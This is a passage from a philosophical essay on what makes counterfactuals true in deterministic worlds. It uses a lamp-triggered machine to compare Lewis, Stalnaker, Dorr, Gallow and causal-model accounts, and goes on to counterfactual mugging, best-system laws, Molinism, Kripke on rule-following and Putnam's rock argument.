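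Each god follows a simple deterministic policy, and any one of them could follow it alone. Using the same principles, Bacon shows that the gods' counterfactuals cannot all be true if it is even possible for the man to move, even if he never tries. If there were only a thousand gods, the man would walk to the nearest mark and stop at the wall there. The other 999 would build nothing, but it could still be true that each would have built its wall if he had reached its mark.

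## What deterministic laws settle about unrealised circumstances

If a god never builds a wall, or a machine never presses a button, no actual event can make it true that they would have done so in other circumstances. If the world is deterministic, its laws are an obvious alternative, because they fix what follows from any complete physical state, including states that never occur. But a complete state specifies every particle in the world, and "the lamp was red on day two" specifies only one fact about a lamp and leaves the rest of the state unspecified.

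### Selecting a set of states

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, represents deterministic laws by a function F. If the world is in state p, the laws require it to be in state F(x, p) x seconds later. F has no value for "the lamp is red", because an enormous number of states contain a red lamp. In some of them the machine is switched off, and in others nobody ever built it. Hájek (2025), in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington making the same point about coins. Even if coin tossing is deterministic, supposing only that you tossed a coin doesn't settle how it would have landed. You would have to suppose every detail of how you tossed it.

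Most theories of counterfactuals therefore work in two stages. They first select some of the possible states, or whole possible worlds, in which the "if" clause holds. The counterfactual is then true if the "then" clause holds in all of them. The counterfactual about the lamp machine is true if the laws lead to a press from every selected state. The theories differ in how they select these states or worlds.

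It seems true that the machine would have pressed if the lamp had been red, and also true that it would not have pressed if the lamp had been red and its arm had jammed. The first claim therefore can't cover every state in which the lamp is red, because the arm has jammed in some of them. Adding a spare arm reverses the answer again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such series Sobel sequences, after Howard Sobel. They suggest that we normally consider only some of the states that fit the "if" clause, and leave out those with jammed arms until someone mentions them.

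### Three ways the lamp could have been red

Suppose the machine runs "red today", and the lamp comes on at eight each morning. On day two the lamp was green, but it could have been red in three ways. This time, the wiring fault affects only the lamp.

| Cause of the red lamp | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The caretaker fitted another bulb the evening before | working | press |
| A loose wire slipped just before eight | working | press |
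| A power surge just before eight turned the lamp red and burned out the machine's motor | broken | no press |

In Robert Stalnaker's 1968 account, a function selects the single world that most resembles the actual world among those where the "if" clause holds. In that world the machine either presses or does not, so one of "it would have pressed" and "it would not have pressed" must be true, a principle called conditional excluded middle.

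David Lewis objected that several worlds can be equally close. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and nothing seems to favour either. When there are closest worlds, Lewis counts a counterfactual as true only if its "then" clause holds in all of them. Hannikainen explains that Lewis therefore accepted that it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. If the bulb world and the surge world are equally close, it is likewise false that the machine would have pressed and false that it would not have.

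Stalnaker responded in 1981 by letting an arbitrary choice break ties. A counterfactual is then true if it holds on every choice, false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. Conditional excluded middle still holds, because on every choice the machine either presses or does not. But neither philosopher's account determines which it would have done.

A third approach uses structural causal models, as in the treatment of randomised agents. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, gives a version of it. Let B, W and U be 1 if there was a new bulb, a wiring fault or a surge, and 0 otherwise. Let L be 1 if the lamp is red, K be 1 if the machine works, and P be 1 if it presses. The equations are:

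- L = 1 if B, W or U is 1, and otherwise L = 0
- K = 1 − U
- P = L × K

In the actual run, B, W and U are all 0, so L and P are 0 and K is 1. To suppose that the lamp was red, we delete the equation for L, set L to 1 and leave everything that L does not influence as it was. The surge variable U stays at 0, the machine still works, and P becomes 1. If we suppose instead that there was a surge, we set U to 1, and P is 0.

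The table gives the status of "if the lamp had been red, the machine would have pressed".

| Closest worlds | Stalnaker (1981) | Lewis | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bulb only | true | true | true |
| New bulb and surge tie | indeterminate | false | true |
| Surge only | false | false | true |

The causal model gives a definite answer because it changes the lamp's colour to red without changing any of the colour's causes. That answer is useful to an engineer who wants to know how the machine responds to red light, but less useful to an insurer if the only likely cause of a red lamp in that building was a surge.

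### Breaking a law or changing the past

For the other two accounts, everything depends on which worlds are closest, and determinism makes that question harder. Dorr sets out the problem with an extra blink, but it works equally well with a lamp. Three claims seem plausible:

1. If the lamp had been red on day two, the distant past would have been exactly as it was.
2. If the lamp had been red on day two, the laws of nature would still have been true.
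3. Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

In a deterministic world, the actual past and the laws together entail that the lamp was green. So if the lamp had been red and the past and laws had stayed the same, it would also have been green. To avoid this contradiction, we have to let either the past or the laws differ, and Lewis let the laws differ. In his closest worlds where the lamp is red, history matches actual history until shortly before the lamp comes on. Then a small miracle happens, a local event that breaks a law of the actual world, such as a wire moving when our laws would have kept it still. After that, our laws hold as usual.

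Lewis had first relied on something like an everyday notion of similarity, which gives bad results. Suppose a press would have rung the bell, brought the caretaker and led to a quarrel that changed both his life and his employer's. A world in which the lamp is red but the machine jams has none of these consequences, so its later history looks much more like ours. By everyday standards it is the closer world, and the machine would not have pressed. In 1979 Lewis replaced everyday similarity with a ranking, which Loewenstein, in *Morgenbesser's Coin*, paraphrases. In order of importance, we should:

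1. avoid big miracles;
2. make the region of perfect match with the actual world as large as possible;
3. avoid small miracles;
4. give little or no weight to regions of imperfect match.

Jamming the machine now makes the world less similar to ours. It takes a second small miracle, and the later history would still match ours only approximately, because the red light has already warmed the casing and left other traces. An approximate match counts for little or nothing toward similarity.

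The ranking handles the three ways less well. It places worlds higher the later they depart from ours, and a new bulb requires a change the evening before. So, other things being equal, the wire and the surge rank above the new bulb. If the wire could slip exactly as late as the surge could happen, they tie, and "it would have pressed" is false. If the surge could happen half a second later than the wire could slip, the ranking implies that the machine would not have pressed. It seems wrong for the answer to depend on which component could have failed last.

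Dorr raises a similar difficulty about a bomb that destroys a flimsy building. Moving the bomb or strengthening the building would take time, whereas a tiny miracle could stop the explosion at the last moment. Lewis's theory may then imply that if the building had not collapsed, the bomb would not have exploded.

### Dorr's case for keeping the laws

Dorr gives up the first claim instead, holding that if the lamp had been red, no law would have been broken but the whole past would have been slightly different. Lewis thought that in a world like ours, such slight differences would soon grow into big ones.

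Dorr replies, first, that in our best deterministic theories a small enough change to the initial state makes an arbitrarily small difference over any finite period, so some lawful world stays extremely close to ours until just before day two. Second, small differences grow rapidly, so worlds almost identical to ours until that moment can diverge widely soon afterwards. For example, there is good reason to think that the lawful worlds that closely match ours until someone spins a roulette wheel include some for each number the ball could land on. They probably also include some in which a loose wire slips.

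Some suppositions need a bigger change. For a large comet to have hit Washington yesterday, it would have had to be on a different path for weeks or years, so astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr allows that we might still hold the approximate history of the Earth fixed, including what the astronomers saw, and suppose that freak events hid the comet from them.

Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, who has spent his career defending a true and simple deterministic law. Nobody gave him a glass of water at yesterday's debate. If the past would have been exactly the same whatever happened at the debate, then Frank's law would have been false, and his career a mistake, if someone had given him one. Frank could then console himself after any foolish act with the thought that his life's work would have been wrong if he had not done it.

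Dorr's own view has a similar consequence for Lavinia, who has spent her career defending the claim that the early universe and the laws together entail that there is no glass on a particular lectern. If there had been a glass there, she would have been wrong. Dorr finds this much easier to accept, because Lavinia chose to base her career on a claim about that lectern. Nobody could state the relevant facts about the early universe in the language of physics, whereas a deterministic law may be short enough to defend in a lecture.

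A critic may object that if the past would have been different if the lamp had been a different colour, then the lamp's colour must affect the past. But Lewis's account also implies some of this dependence, because it allows a short transition before the event during which history already differs. Dorr concludes that one thing can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it.

The two views usually agree about the lamp machine. On both, someone built the same machine with the same program, and the lamp was green on day one. They could differ if the machine takes its hidden bit from the motion of a few atoms, because a slightly different past might change the bit. In reply to a similar case, Dorr says that the facts we hold fixed can include the exact positions of particular atoms, if we are talking about those positions.

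Dorr also has more freedom in choosing among the three ways. In one of his examples, Fred tells Mary on the phone that if he were with her, he would hug her. If a freak gust of wind had carried him there at the last moment, he might have been too shaken to hug anyone, so it is better to suppose that he set out earlier in the ordinary way. Similarly, we can suppose that the caretaker changed the bulb the evening before. On Dorr's view, how far back we go depends on context, so the laws alone do not settle the choice between the bulb and the surge.

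### Gallow's attempt to avoid both

Gallow wants to keep both the past and the laws, partly because giving up either causes trouble for causal decision theory, which recommends the option that would have the best consequences on average. Many versions of the theory use counterfactuals to work out those consequences. Suppose you are certain that the world is deterministic and that no law is ever broken, and you can choose between two bets.

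| | No law is ever broken | A law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is clearly better, but the theory recommends b if a law would have been broken had you chosen differently. In that case, if you take a, you must think that b would have paid $11, and if you take b, you must think that a would have paid nothing, so b looks better either way. On Dorr's view, the same thing happens with bets on the initial state of the universe.

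Gallow's solution uses separate causal models. One represents your choice and whether a law is broken. Neither influences the other, so no law is broken in the model even when we change your choice. Another represents your choice and the initial state, which also stays the same when we change your choice. In Gallow's theory, a counterfactual is true if some correct model implies it. So it is true that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken, and it is also true that the initial state would have been the same.

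We can't combine these results. In a correct model, every combination of values has to be possible, but no possible world has the same initial state, unbroken laws and a different choice. No correct model therefore contains variables for the initial state, the laws and the choice together, so the theory doesn't determine whether the laws and the initial state would both have stayed the same had the choice been different. If forced to choose, Gallow would call this indeterminate.

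Schwarz describes Gallow's theory and raises eleven worries about it in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One concerns Gallow's claim that your choice does not influence whether a law is broken. On Lewis's picture, every nearby world in which you choose differently contains a miracle and the actual world does not, so whether a law is broken seems to depend on your choice. Gallow avoids this by counting the actual world as only one of the closest worlds in which you choose as you did. In the others you make the same choice in a slightly different way, and some of them contain miracles. Schwarz objects that the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any other world is, so by "closest" Gallow must mean something other than "most similar".

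Gallow includes the extra worlds because, without them, any past event would count as sufficient for everything that followed. For example, the birth of Jesus would count as sufficient for the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, because both happened in the only world we checked. This seems a good reason to consider more than one world when testing for causal influence, but it does not explain what kind of closeness determines which worlds to include.

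Another of Schwarz's objections concerns two deals, one that pays if no law is broken and one that pays if the initial state is as you believe. Gallow's theory recommends both. If someone combines them into one, the theory makes no recommendation, although the combined deal seems to offer nothing new. Gallow replies that it can be reasonable to bet that a coin will not land heads, and reasonable to bet that it will not land tails, but unreasonable to bet that it will do neither. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a bet on "neither" pays only if both claims hold, whereas a combined deal can pay exactly what the two separate deals would have paid.

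### Whether most counterfactuals are false

However we treat the laws and the past, we can suspect that the selected set is too small. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues for the conclusion in his title. The *Knowability* blog (2007) summarises the argument in two premises:

1. If the machine might not have pressed, then it is false that it would have pressed.
2. If there was any chance, however small, of a red lamp without a press, then the machine might not have pressed.

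Vagueness in the "if" clause has the same effect as chance, so the argument also applies to a deterministic world. If a surge could have turned the lamp red, the machine might not have pressed. Ruling out surges would not be enough to guarantee that it would have. Dorr argues that in some lawful worlds that approximately match ours until now, the air in a room suddenly gathers in one corner. In another such world, the air presumably holds back the machine's arm.

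Dorr's theory usually leaves such worlds out of the selected set. Hájek thinks theories based on the "most similar" worlds should not ignore outcomes that had a real chance of occurring. Most people he has asked think it false that if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy. They give the same answer when "Rome or Baghdad" is replaced with a great ancient city on a river beginning with "Ti", which fits both Rome (on the Tiber) and Baghdad (on the Tigris). Yet Rome may well be the closer possibility. If "the lamp was red" works in the same way, we have to consider the surge even if a new bulb would have been a smaller change.

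Schwarz doubts that this evidence supports scepticism. In *Paper on unspecific antecedents* he argues that an account based on chances, which Hájek prefers, can't explain how we understand such sentences. He hints at an explanation based on how speakers and listeners reason about each other. If that explanation is right, sentences such as the one about Rome and Baghdad would be weaker evidence for the claim that a counterfactual is false whenever its "if" clause could hold in a way that leads to a different outcome.

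Others reject one of the premises. Hannikainen explains that, for Stalnaker, "it might not have pressed" means only that the speaker cannot rule this out, so it can be true even though the machine would have pressed. *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (Stefánsson, 2017) proposes that basic facts about what would have happened make counterfactuals true. Hájek objects that this requires a separate basic fact for every possible supposition, and further facts about what those facts would have been.

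A less extravagant reply is that a few exceptions don't matter. *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* (Leitgeb, 2012) allows a counterfactual to be true even if its "then" clause fails in some relevant worlds, as long as those worlds are not too common. If two per cent of the ways for the lamp to be red involved a surge, it could still be true that the machine would have pressed.

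But a fixed limit on exceptions would create another problem. Suppose a hundred such machines have separate lamps and power supplies. We could say of each machine that it would have pressed if all the lamps had been red, but we could not say that all hundred would have pressed, because the chance of that is only about 13 per cent.

Sandgren and Steele (2021) draw on the fact that many sciences study a limited domain, and that their laws often carry an unstated condition that circumstances are suitable for that domain. A heart crushed by a falling tree does not refute a biologist's description of how hearts respond to exercise. Similarly, an engineer can claim that the machine would have pressed without meaning the claim to cover surges or freak movements of air. This seems right about what engineers mean, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a surge would have happened.

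### Several possible actions in a deterministic world

Another way to leave out physical detail is to describe the world at the level of agents. The philosopher Christian List argued in *Free Will, Determinism, and the Possibility of Doing Otherwise* (2014) that an agent can have several possible actions even if physics allows only one. A description of an agent's situation, beliefs and aims fits many physical states, and the laws may lead from some of them to one action and from others to another. So at the level of agents, a situation has more than one possible continuation, although each physical state has only one.

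Suppose a machine does not observe the room temperature, but on a green day it presses if the room is above 20 degrees and otherwise does not. A description that includes only what the machine has observed leaves both actions possible. Critics can object that this is only because the description omits the temperature. If the room was at 15 degrees, the machine was never going to press, however it is described. List answers that questions about what an agent can do belong at the level of agents, where the extra physical detail has no place. That may be a good account of the word "can", but it leaves open what this machine would have done in that room.

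List's argument does not give a working lamp machine a second possible action. The machine's action depends only on its observations, so a description that includes its program and observations leaves only one possible action. The machine seems to have several only if the description also omits some of its observations, as when someone watches "red earlier" without knowing about the earlier red lamp.

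### When the machine's response is settled

If the machine works and runs the same program in every selected world, its policy determines its response to each history. If the table also lists a press for every history in those worlds, the laws lead to a press from every selected state. An observer can then answer the question without settling whether the lamp became red through a miracle or a slightly different past, or whether the world with the new bulb is closer to the actual world than the one with the loose wire.

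The "if" clause can fit more than one history. Suppose the lamp had been red on at least one of the first two days. Six histories up to day three fit this. The "red earlier" machine presses on day three in all six, so it would have pressed. The "red today" machine presses in only three, so whether it would have pressed depends on which histories the selected worlds contain.

The answer may also differ between selected worlds because the machine's condition differs. If one of those worlds contains the surge, the entry for GR is still a press there, but the machine never carries it out. The observer can avoid this by asking what the machine would have done if the lamp had been red and the machine had gone on working normally. This is usually what people mean when they ask how a machine responds. But if "working normally" means doing what its program specifies, the answer comes from the program,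 and she learns from the laws only whether a particular physical machine would have gone on working.

Even with a working machine, she may have to decide what else would have stayed the same. For example, if the lamp had been red on day two, what "red today" did on day three would depend on the lamp's colour that day. If a deterministic process chose green for day three, and neither the colour on day two nor whatever changed it would have affected that process, then the lamp would still have been green on day three and the machine would not have pressed.

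Philosophers disagree about cases where a genuinely random process chose the lamp's colour. Loewenstein discusses a gambler called Lucky, who bets on tails just before a random device makes a coin land heads. Most people think that Lucky would have won if he had bet on heads. Arif Ahmed argues that they are right, because the bet made no difference to the coin. Loewenstein replies that a different bet would have put Lucky in a different possible world, where the device could have produced either result. On Ahmed's reasoning, the lamp would still have been green on day three, and the machine would not have pressed. On Loewenstein's, the lamp could have been either colour, so it is false that the machine would have pressed and also false that it would not have.

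## Whether a policy adds counterfactual facts to those the laws supply

If a machine's policy is to press on red, perhaps the policy alone makes it true that the machine would have pressed had it seen red, even if the laws of physics leave that open. This matters in a puzzle from decision theory where a predictor pays people according to what they would have done.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov imagines Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what people do. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You hear about the arrangement after the toss. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing was worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100.

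Nesov asks whether you should pay, but the puzzle's assumption about counterfactuals is easier to see if the coin lands heads. Omega must then decide whether to send you $10,000, and the decision depends on what you would have done on tails. Nesov writes that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth", which implies that there is one. A reader of the post invented a rival, No-mega, that pays $10,000 to people who would have refused. This reverses the incentives, but the payment still depends on the same hypothetical response.

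Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has proposed that a counterfactual is real if it can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. A realist in this sense thinks that after the coin lands heads, there is still a fact about what you would have done if it had landed tails. A non-realist thinks there is only a fact about how Omega computes its answer, and that no way of computing it is the correct one.

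The two positions have different implications when predictors disagree. Suppose one predictor reads the "red today" machine's entry for GR and finds a press. Another simulates the whole room, with a power surge that turns the lamp red and burns out the motor, and finds no press. If there is a fact about whether the machine would have pressed, at most one predictor is right. A non-realist can hold that both calculated correctly and that neither calculation is a better account of what the machine "would have" done.

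Demski applies the test to three ways of writing down your response to tails.

| Formula | Status once the coin has landed heads |
|---|---|
| "Tails → you pay", which is false only if the coin lands tails and you do not pay | always true |
| The probability that you pay, given tails | undefined, because tails now has probability zero |
| A(tails) = pay, where A is the function from your observations to your actions | true for some functions and false for others |

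The arrow cannot describe unrealised responses, because after heads "tails → you refuse" is also true. Only the function can still differ between agents after heads, so only it passes the test. Demski concludes that anyone who treats an agent as a function from observations to actions has already assumed that there are facts about responses the agent never gives.

Jessica Taylor, whose doubts about facts concerning alternative actions had prompted the exchange, replied that when tails is something the agent observes, A(tails) = pay is an ordinary fact of logic that anyone can establish by running the program. She is right about the function A, but mathematics also contains a function B that matches A on heads and refuses to pay on tails. Logic fixes the values of both functions but does not determine which one you implement, and your behaviour after heads fits either.

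So something else has to connect the agent to one function. Perhaps physics determines everything the agent does, and its policy summarizes part of that behaviour. Perhaps physics leaves the agent's actions open, and the policy is an additional law of its world. Or perhaps it is a fact that the agent would respond in a certain way, and neither physics nor any rule explains it.

### When physics determines the machine's actions

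The forum post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* describes two circuits, each with a 1,000-ohm resistor. In one, the supply holds the voltage at 1 volt, and in the other, it holds the current at 1 milliamp. The meter readings are the same in both circuits, but they would have differed if someone had fitted a resistor with a different resistance.

| | Fixed voltage | Fixed current |
|---|---|---|
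| Actual readings, 1,000 ohms | 1 volt, 1 milliamp | 1 volt, 1 milliamp |
| Readings if someone had fitted 2,000 ohms | 1 volt, 0.5 milliamps | 2 volts, 1 milliamp |

This difference has a physical basis in the supplies, though it does not show in the resistor or the readings. The same can be true of lamp machines. Two machines might both run "red today", but with the wire from the red sensor to the arm cut in one of them. Neither machine uses this wire in three green days, so neither presses. If the lamp had been red on day two, the intact machine would have pressed and the other would not. If physics determines what the machines do, two machines could not differ in this way without some physical difference, such as a cut wire.

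On this reading, the policy adds no facts to those that the machine's physical state and the laws supply, but it does add a choice of which changes to consider. The lamp machine's table has rows for different colours but none for different room temperatures or blows with a hammer. The laws would also support tables of the machine's responses to those changes.

The choice is not arbitrary, because some sets of questions need much less information than others. As the post explains, an engineer can answer a wide range of questions about voltages and currents from a few numbers for each component. But someone who wanted to know a few voltages, the mass of some components, and the remainder when the number of protons in a wire is divided by three would need unrelated information for each. The makers of the lamp machine built it so that hardly anything except the lamp's colour affects whether it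 presses. Fourteen entries can therefore replace a description of every atom for questions about how the machine responds to the lamp, though not for questions about hammers.

An engineer who uses the table has also chosen to assume that the machine is in working order, which rules out surges. But if the arm had rusted solid by day two, the machine would not have pressed when the lamp was red, even though its program would still have returned "press". In that case, someone who insists that the machine's policy is to press on red is describing its program or what its makers intended.

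A reader objected that the post explains counterfactuals with more counterfactuals. The post treats claims about other resistors as physical facts because an engineer can swap the resistor and see what happens. Unless she does so, "can" only means that something would happen if she did. The post's author accepted this and agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong to our map of the world. He added that a map has to match the world to be useful, so there is less room for personal choice than this might suggest.

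### When the laws leave the action open

Physics might not determine what the agent does. In Alexei's video game, the rules determine what appears on the screen after he presses each button, but nothing in the game determines which button he presses. A world's physical laws could similarly cover the lamp, the wiring and the caretaker but allow the machine's arm to move or stay still on any day. A rule for the arm would then be a further law of that world.

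In two worlds of this kind, this machine's lamp is green on all three days and its arm never moves. The worlds have the same physical laws and the same particles in the same places at all times. But the rule for the arm is "never" in one world and "red today" in the other. If the lamp had been red on day two, the arm would have moved in the second world but not in the first. An engineer who opened the casings would find no physical difference between these two machines, unlike the two with different wiring.

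It is controversial whether these are two possible worlds or two descriptions of the same one. The philosopher Carroll discusses a similar case in physics. Suppose there are exactly ten kinds of fundamental particle, which makes 55 possible kinds of two-particle interaction, and scientists have studied 54 of them. If the remaining kind never occurs, it still seems that there could be a law about it, but many different laws would fit everything that ever happens. Carroll uses the case to support the view that facts about laws do not reduce to facts about events.

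David Lewis held that the world is at bottom "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* quotes him, and that the laws reduce to that mosaic. PhilPapers' *Best-Systems Analyses* explains how. Someone who knew everything that ever happens could organise it into different systems of general statements. Some would be simpler, and some would be stronger, meaning that they contain more information about the world. The laws are the generalisations in the system that combines simplicity and strength far better than its rivals.

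In a standard example, no sphere of gold or uranium is ever a mile wide, but physicists count only the statement about uranium as a law. On Lewis's account, this is because a strong and simple theory of uranium already implies that such a sphere is impossible. Adding the statement about gold would make the system of laws longer and add little of interest.

The best system can also contain laws about circumstances that never arise. Newton's first law implies that a body with no forces acting on it does not accelerate. There may never have been such a body, but this can still be a law because it belongs to a simple theory that describes many bodies that forces do act on. Similarly, a rule for the arm could cover red lamps even if this machine never receives one.

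Suppose that this machine is the only one of its kind and runs for just three days. "Never" and "red today" both imply that the arm stays still on green days, so they describe its history equally well, but "never" is simpler. If this is enough to put "never" in the best system, then "never" is the law, and the machine would not have pressed at a red lamp. In that case, there was only one world all along, and "red today" is not its law.

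An observer who infers the machine's policy using a simplicity prior also favours "never" after three green days. In the earlier case, simplicity was only a guide to an independent fact about the machine, and it could mislead her. In this world, simplicity also helps determine the fact. Once she knows the whole history and weighs simplicity and strength as Lewis's account requires, no hidden fact remains for her to get wrong. She can still be wrong before then, because the laws summarise all of history and she has seen only part of it.

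What this machine would have done can also depend on other machines. Suppose the world also contains a thousand machines of the same design, each of which presses whenever its own lamp is red. One rule for the design, "press when today's lamp is red", then covers all of them. To give this machine the rule "never", the best system would need an exception that explains nothing else. So this machine would have pressed if its lamp had been red, although it behaved exactly as it did when it was the only one. The other machines help make this answer true, whereas Déletang and colleagues used similar agents only as evidence of what an unknown agent would have done.

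The answer can depend on the future. If the machine runs for years and presses at its first red lamp on day 1,000, the best system may include "red today", in which case the machine would have pressed on day two had the lamp been red. Day 1,000 need not have any causal influence on day two for this to be true. Still, many people would expect the truth about day two to depend on what the machine was like at the time.

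Critics also worry that the account makes laws depend on us. According to the encyclopedia, what counts as simple, or as the best balance between simplicity and strength, seems to depend on people's abilities and interests. Program length raised a similar problem because it depends on the programming language. Lewis required the systems to mention only natural properties, which excludes some contrived languages. But if the remaining standards are equally good and favour different rules, or if no rule is far better than the others, there is no law about red lamps and the counterfactual is indeterminate.

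Dorst's *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* (2018) keeps Lewis's general approach and adapts it to explain why creatures like us want to discover laws. If we want them partly because we need them for prediction, the link between the observer's methods and the facts about red lamps becomes even closer. Such a link is easier to accept for a law that scientists use every day than for a rule about a lamp that was never red.

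### When laws govern events

Philosophers who think that laws govern what happens, rather than just summarise it, can accept that there are two all-green worlds. In each, the arm's rule for a red lamp is real even though the lamp is never red. The counterfactual is therefore determinate, but an observer may be unable to discover it even with unlimited computing power and a complete record of everything that ever happens, because both rules fit that record. She could turn the lamp red to find out, but then the history would no longer be all green.

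The blog post *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* describes a case in which knowing what actually happens doesn't tell you what would have happened otherwise. A time traveller who has seen the future offers you the chance to toss a fair coin, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails. He tells you that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. If you play, you can be confident that you will lose. If you decline, he has told you nothing about how your coin would have landed, because he has seen only what actually happens.

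The thought experiments that philosophers use against Lewis's kind of view usually describe two worlds with the same events but different laws. Beebee (2000) argues that these persuade only people who already think of laws as governing events. Someone who thinks of laws as summaries has no reason to accept that the two worlds differ. The pair of all-green worlds has the same weakness, so it shows what the two sides disagree about but cannot settle which is right.

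This disagreement about an extra law matters less for an ordinary lamp machine. If its sensor, wire and arm all obey physical laws, those laws already cover its response to red, so the rule for the arm is not an extra law. Observations of many other sensors and wires have confirmed the physical laws. Even an observer who thinks that laws govern can therefore find out how the machine would respond by inspecting it.

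### Responses with nothing to explain them

A policy could also be a list of facts that have no further explanation. On this view, the machine would have pressed at GR, but nothing about its wiring, its history or the laws makes this true. Theologians have argued for centuries about a similar view of human choices.

In the 1580s, Jesuits and Dominicans began to dispute how God could control history if people have free will. The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God knows what every possible free creature would do in every possible situation, and arranges the situations accordingly. Knowing this is something like having the policy of every possible person. Molina called it middle knowledge, and his view is now known as Molinism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Middle Knowledge* places middle knowledge between God's knowledge of what is necessary and God's knowledge of what he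 intends to do.

Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, argues that there are no facts about what someone would freely have done in other circumstances, so there is nothing for God to know. His main example comes from the First Book of Samuel, where David is in Keilah and his enemy Saul plans to attack it. David asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves, and neither happens. The Jesuits concluded that God knew what Saul would have done if David had stayed.

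Adams looks for something that could make it true that Saul would have besieged the city:

- An actual siege cannot make it true, because there was none.
- Logical necessity cannot, because David could have stayed without a siege following as a matter of logic.
- Causal necessity could, but the Jesuits held that a choice is free only if nothing causally determines it.
- Saul's intentions and character are not enough, because a free person can have a change of mind or act out of character. They support only the claim that he would probably have besieged the city.

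This became known as the grounding objection. Adams therefore rejects conditional excluded middle for such cases. Saul might or might not have besieged Keilah, and neither "he would have" nor "he would not have" is true. David could still act sensibly on the belief that Saul would probably besiege the city, but Molina's account requires God to know with certainty what Saul would do.

Molina's explanation was that God's mind is so perfect that it knows with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, objected that fully comprehending something already means understanding everything there is to understand about it. If there is no fact to grasp, a more powerful mind does not help, and neither does unlimited computing power. Suárez proposed instead that each possible person has the property of being someone who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation,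 and that nothing else gives them this property. Adams replied that he had no idea what such a property would be, though he admitted that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who had reinvented the theory, used similarity between possible worlds to explain these conditionals. Adams thought this only restated the problem. Saul never besieged Keilah in our world, so a world in which he acts out of character and leaves it alone might well be more like ours overall than one in which he besieges it. If we count only similarities of causal law and character, we rely on grounds that Adams had already rejected.

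Adams also objected that the possible-worlds account gets the order of explanation wrong. God is supposed to decide whom to create partly because of what they would freely do. But on this account, what they would do depends on which world is actual, and that depends on whom God creates, so the facts would be settled too late for God to use them in deciding.

In a passage quoted in the blog post *Why Molinists Don't Know What They're Talking About* (2005), Plantinga also questioned whether every truth needs something to make it true. He found it clearer that some claims about what people would freely do could be true than that all truths need such grounds. There are other hard cases for the principle, such as the truth that there are no dragons, which does not seem to need any particular thing to make it true.

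The reply weakens the general principle, but it does not explain why Saul would have besieged the city rather than left it alone. Saying that a counterfactual fact makes it true that he would have done so is no more informative. Some critics add that if such a fact were in place before Saul chose, the fact and his situation would together determine his choice, and he would not be free in the required sense. William Lane Craig later argued that Molinists can answer the grounding objection, but *Craig On The Grounding Objection To Middle Knowledge* (2004) argues that his answer fails.

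Counterfactuals about a deterministic machine don't require facts of this kind. Adams set causal necessity aside only because the Jesuits' idea of freedom excluded it. That reason doesn't apply to a lamp machine, so its wiring can make it true that it would have pressed.

The objection does apply to the imagined world in which physics doesn't settle what the arm does, provided no other law there settles it. The eleven unrealised rows would then be eleven unconnected facts. A single rule would explain many rows, so an observer who found it would learn about all of them. If the rows are independent, even seeing ten of them would give her no reason to expect anything in particular of the eleventh.

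### Whether a machine has only one policy

The reading in which physics determines everything seems best for real machines, but it assumes that a physical machine has one definite policy. Policies and programs are abstract, and *Computational Implementation* (2016) points out that abstract models have no place or time and cause nothing. An object counts as running a particular program only if a certain relation holds between them, which philosophers call implementation.

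Saul Kripke raised a problem about following rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both rules, and Kripke argues that it is hard to find any other fact about her that shows she meant plus. Her dispositions to answer don't show it, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

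Kripke thought machines have the same problem. A machine can handle only finitely many inputs before it wears out, and its gears can slip. To call a slip a malfunction, we must compare it with the program the machine is supposed to run. That program depends on the designer's intentions, which are as open to the sceptic's question as anyone else's. Suppose a surge burns out the lamp machine's motor on a red day. We can say that its policy is "red today" and the missed press is a fault, or that it correctly follows the rule "press when the lamp is red, unless there has been a surge". The physical facts fit both descriptions. Similarly, a machine with one bit of memory has a definite entry for a history of a million days only if we ignore the rust that would have stopped it long before.

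This is a serious problem for the claim that the machine ought to have pressed, but less serious for the claim that it would have. On both descriptions, the machine would have pressed at a red lamp if there had been no surge, and would not have pressed if a surge had burned out its motor. The descriptions differ over which of these responses counts as correct.

### Whether a rock has every policy

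Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument as it applies to automata without inputs.

1. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Tiny outside influences ensure that it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇.
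2. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B.
3. Count the rock as in state A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and as in state B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

With other labels, the rock would match any other automaton of this kind. If such a match were enough for implementation, the rock would be implementing all of these automata at once.

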